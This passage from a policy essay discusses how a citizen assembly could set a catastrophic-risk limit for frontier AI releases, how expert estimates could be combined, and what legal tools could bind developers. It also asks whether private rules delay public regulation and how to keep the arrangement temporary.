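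Both rules can be defended. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe, whereas the median doesn't account for how bad things would be if the most worried expert were right. But the developer could fairly object that the ordinary average lets one expert veto the release. If one of the five answers 1 in 1,000, the average is at least 1 in 5,000, which is enough to block the release whatever the other four think.

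Dividing the limit also raises unsolved problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no established way to combine different AI risks into one judgement, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model. Some older industries accept a higher risk in one place if the operator has reduced another risk by at least as much. Under that rule, the developer in the example could run a biological risk of 1 in 50,000 if its other three risks were negligible.

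Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code of Practice requires. A tenfold margin would lower the developer's limit to 1 in 2 million, so the model would fail even on the most optimistic expert's estimate.

### Who makes the remaining choices

The rule for combining experts' estimates determines who bears the consequences of what the experts don't know. If the rule is too optimistic, the public runs a larger risk than the assembly accepted. If it is too cautious, developers lose revenue and patients may wait longer for treatments. Choosing the rule is a value judgment, like setting the limit, so the assembly should do it before any expert gives an estimate. If the developer chooses instead, it can defeat a strict limit by picking an optimistic rule. Experts can help by showing members how each rule would treat some hypothetical cases.

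The convener has a different kind of power, because it writes the question, chooses the organisers and pays them. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that cross-industry initiatives can't necessarily count as independent when the leading developers provide almost all their money. By that standard, the Frontier Model Forum could help pay for an assembly but shouldn't run it. A university or charity would be more independent but would have no mandate from voters. An elected legislature would have that mandate, and could convene an assembly by resolution without first agreeing on a law to regulate AI. Legislatures in several countries could convene one together, which would give a voice to at least some of the people at risk abroad.

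Someone also has to decide when to revise the result. Experts should be able to tighten a capability threshold at once, for example if they discover that a test understates a model's abilities. Loosening one should take longer and require published reasons and a check by auditors. Only a new assembly should be able to change the limit or the rule for combining estimates. Developers could ask for a change, as anyone could, but shouldn't vote on it.

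### Ways to bind a developer under existing law

A company can sincerely promise to obey an assembly and still be free to break the promise. Existing law offers four ways to make that harder:

| Method | Used by frontier developers? | Who can enforce it | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes, by OpenAI | The other party | Both parties agree to end it |
| Company charter | Yes, for control and directors' duties | Mainly shareholders | Shareholders or a controlling body amend it |
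| Investor or customer conditions | No clear case tied to catastrophic risk | The investor or customer | Refinance, or find another customer |
| Liability for broken promises | Yes, under California's SB 53 | Mainly public officials and investors | Rewrite the promise before breaking it |

OpenAI's contract dates from October 2025, when the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's attorney general supervises charities and could have objected to the change because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state's approval. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety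 matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays to models twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. His testimony is some evidence against the claim by Robert Weissman of Public Citizen that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee took part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

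The contract has several weak points. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but doesn't need permission. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can give up. A future attorney general could agree to end the contract. The people at risk from OpenAI's models didn't sign it, so they probably can't sue to enforce it.

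A developer could sign a similar contract with an independent trustee and promise to pay more than it could gain by breaking the assembly's limit. Courts often refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the other party's interest, so the trustee would also need the right to seek an order stopping the release.

A charter is harder to change than a safety framework, because amending it generally requires both board and shareholder approval. OpenAI wrote its directors' safety duty into its charter, as an earlier review by Not For Private Gain confirmed. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, allows a charter to restrict what the board may decide, so a developer could put its promise to obey an assembly in its charter.

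Anthropic has used its charter to determine who governs the company rather than how much risk they may accept. In October, before the company sold shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect four of the seven directors, and nothing in the charter let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust's agreement is secret, however, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Later that month, Anthropic's filing for the share sale set out five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Such structures can protect a board from impatient investors whether the board is careful or careless.

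Investors in other industries have attached conditions to their money. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds that would pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest if it missed its 2023 target for carbon emissions. It missed the target and had to pay. On $10 billion of debt, the same condition would cost an AI developer $25 million a year, which it might be willing to pay to release a model early. Customers could refuse to buy from a developer that broke the limit, but they would be tempted to buy anyway if its model was better and their competitors were using it.

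Companies can also face penalties for breaking public promises. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a government order about its privacy promises. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 over claims that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so false statements about a risk limit could expose it to similar claims. But courts tend to dismiss complaints about vague assurances, so a company risks much more legal liability by promising to keep a risk below 1 in 200,000 than by promising to keep it "very low".

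Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer by up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the one that counts under this law, is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. The older document provides for outside evaluations and tests of safeguards, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside input. SB 53 also lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

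A developer that wanted its commitment to be believed would use at least two of these methods. It could put the duty to obey the limit in its charter and sign a contract giving an outside trustee the right to enforce that duty. Neither the shareholders nor the trustee could then remove the obligation alone.

### Can the parts authorise the whole?

If no assembly, expert panel, auditor or company has the right to choose a risk level for the public, it is hard to see how they could gain that right by working together. Combining them helps with representation, competence and the power to bind developers, but the people at risk still haven't authorised any of them to decide.

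Defenders might reply that institutions often have authority that their members lack. Neither a juror nor a forensic scientist can convict anyone alone, but a court that relies on both can. However, a court has that authority because the law created it and specified how its parts work together.

Britain's Takeover Panel is a closer comparison. Financial institutions in the City of London set it up in 1968 to police company takeovers, and firms generally obeyed it although it had no statutory powers. In *Datafin*, the Court of Appeal ruled that judges could review the Panel's decisions because it performed a public function. The court noted that the government had deliberately relied on the Panel and that other bodies could use their legal powers to support it. A private body can therefore gain something like public authority, but the Panel did so because the government chose to leave takeover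 regulation to it. No government has done the same for a body that would limit catastrophic AI risk.

A better reply is that developers don't need anyone's authorisation to restrain themselves. If the limit blocks a model, the company gives up a release it was free to give up. But releasing a model that the limit allows exposes other people to danger, and an assembly's approval doesn't make that their own choice. A developer could properly cite the combined procedure as its reason for stopping, but not as proof that the public had consented to the remaining risk. This fits the view that a provisional body has a better claim to forbid risks than to permit them.

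### Would private rules delay public ones?

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The combined procedure aims to include every frontier developer, so it could weaken support for strict AI regulation in the same way.

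British press regulation shows how long such a delay can last. In 1990 an official committee under Sir David Calcutt gave the press a final chance to regulate itself, and the newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission. Calcutt concluded in 1993 that the commission had failed and recommended a tribunal with legal powers. The government didn't create one, and the commission lasted until 2014, three years after a scandal over journalists hacking people's phones. Politicians had other reasons to avoid state control of the press, so the commission wasn't solely responsible for the delay.

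Private rules can also prepare the way for public ones. The precautions that scientists agreed at Asilomar became the basis of federal guidelines 16 months later. Parliament did not give the Takeover Panel legal powers until 2006, 38 years after the Panel was founded. In American nuclear power, the industry's training programmes delayed binding rules but made them easy to adopt later.

It is too early to tell which pattern the White House Accord will follow. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving it legal force, while Duball reports that the country will stick to self-regulation. The six companies have since agreed to aim for a board-level review of compliance by the end of January, in addition to their deadline for hiring auditors. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026)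 reports that the promises remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A scheme like this could reduce the pressure for a law long before anyone knows whether it works.

A private system could still be worth some delay. Suppose, hypothetically, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% with no common limit, 0.05% under a private system and 0.01% under a law. Without the private system, the law would take effect after two years. The total risk over ten years in each case would be roughly:

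- No private system, law after two years: 2 × 0.1% + 8 × 0.01% = 0.28%
- Private system, law after four years: 4 × 0.05% + 6 × 0.01% = 0.26%
- Private system, law after five years: 5 × 0.05% + 5 × 0.01% = 0.30%

In this example, the private system does more good than harm if it delays the law by less than two and a half years. If no law was coming anyway, it would be worth having for as long as it worked. Nobody can know in advance which situation they are in, which is a good reason to limit how long the private system can last.

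### Keeping the arrangement temporary

An expiry date is the obvious safeguard, but people can extend it. Congress originally limited the Price-Anderson Act, its 1957 cap on nuclear liability, to ten years, but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

A simple expiry date would also reward developers for waiting, because the limit would disappear along with the body that set it. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind an organisation for two years, or until a stated event such as a model passing a particular test. For a risk limit, an assembly of new members could decide every two years whether to renew the arrangement. If it refused, or if nobody convened it, the organisers would immediately lose the power to loosen the limit. Developers would have to obey the last limit for another year, which would give legislators time to act. Regular renewal would also allow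 the limit to be updated as evidence improves, which is one reason *AI risk thresholds*, from the International Center for Future Generations, recommends interim thresholds with repeated updates.

The organisers should keep a public record that a later authority could use. It would include the limit and the reasons for it, the members' votes, each expert's estimate, the rule for combining estimates, and every breach and its consequences. It should also list who paid for the process and what the participating companies were lobbying for. Developers should promise not to cite the arrangement as a reason to postpone legislation, and the record would make it easy to show if one broke that promise.

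A duty to hand over needs a clear trigger, or the organisers could always say that the government wasn't ready. The trigger could be a law that gives a public authority the power both to set a risk limit and to stop a model that exceeds it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could only test models and give advice, so it wouldn't qualify. The new authority would also need the evidence behind earlier decisions. Confidentiality agreements might prevent auditors from supplying it, so developers should agree at the start that the authority will receive unredacted reports and test data.

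Several countries could create such authorities and might choose different limits. For example, France allows a 1-in-100,000 chance of reactor failure per reactor-year, while the United States allows 1 in 10,000, according to Behrens and Özcan. A model released under a loose limit in one country can cause a catastrophe in another. The handover might therefore have to happen in stages. Each authority would take over the developers it can legally stop, and the private limit would continue to cover the rest.
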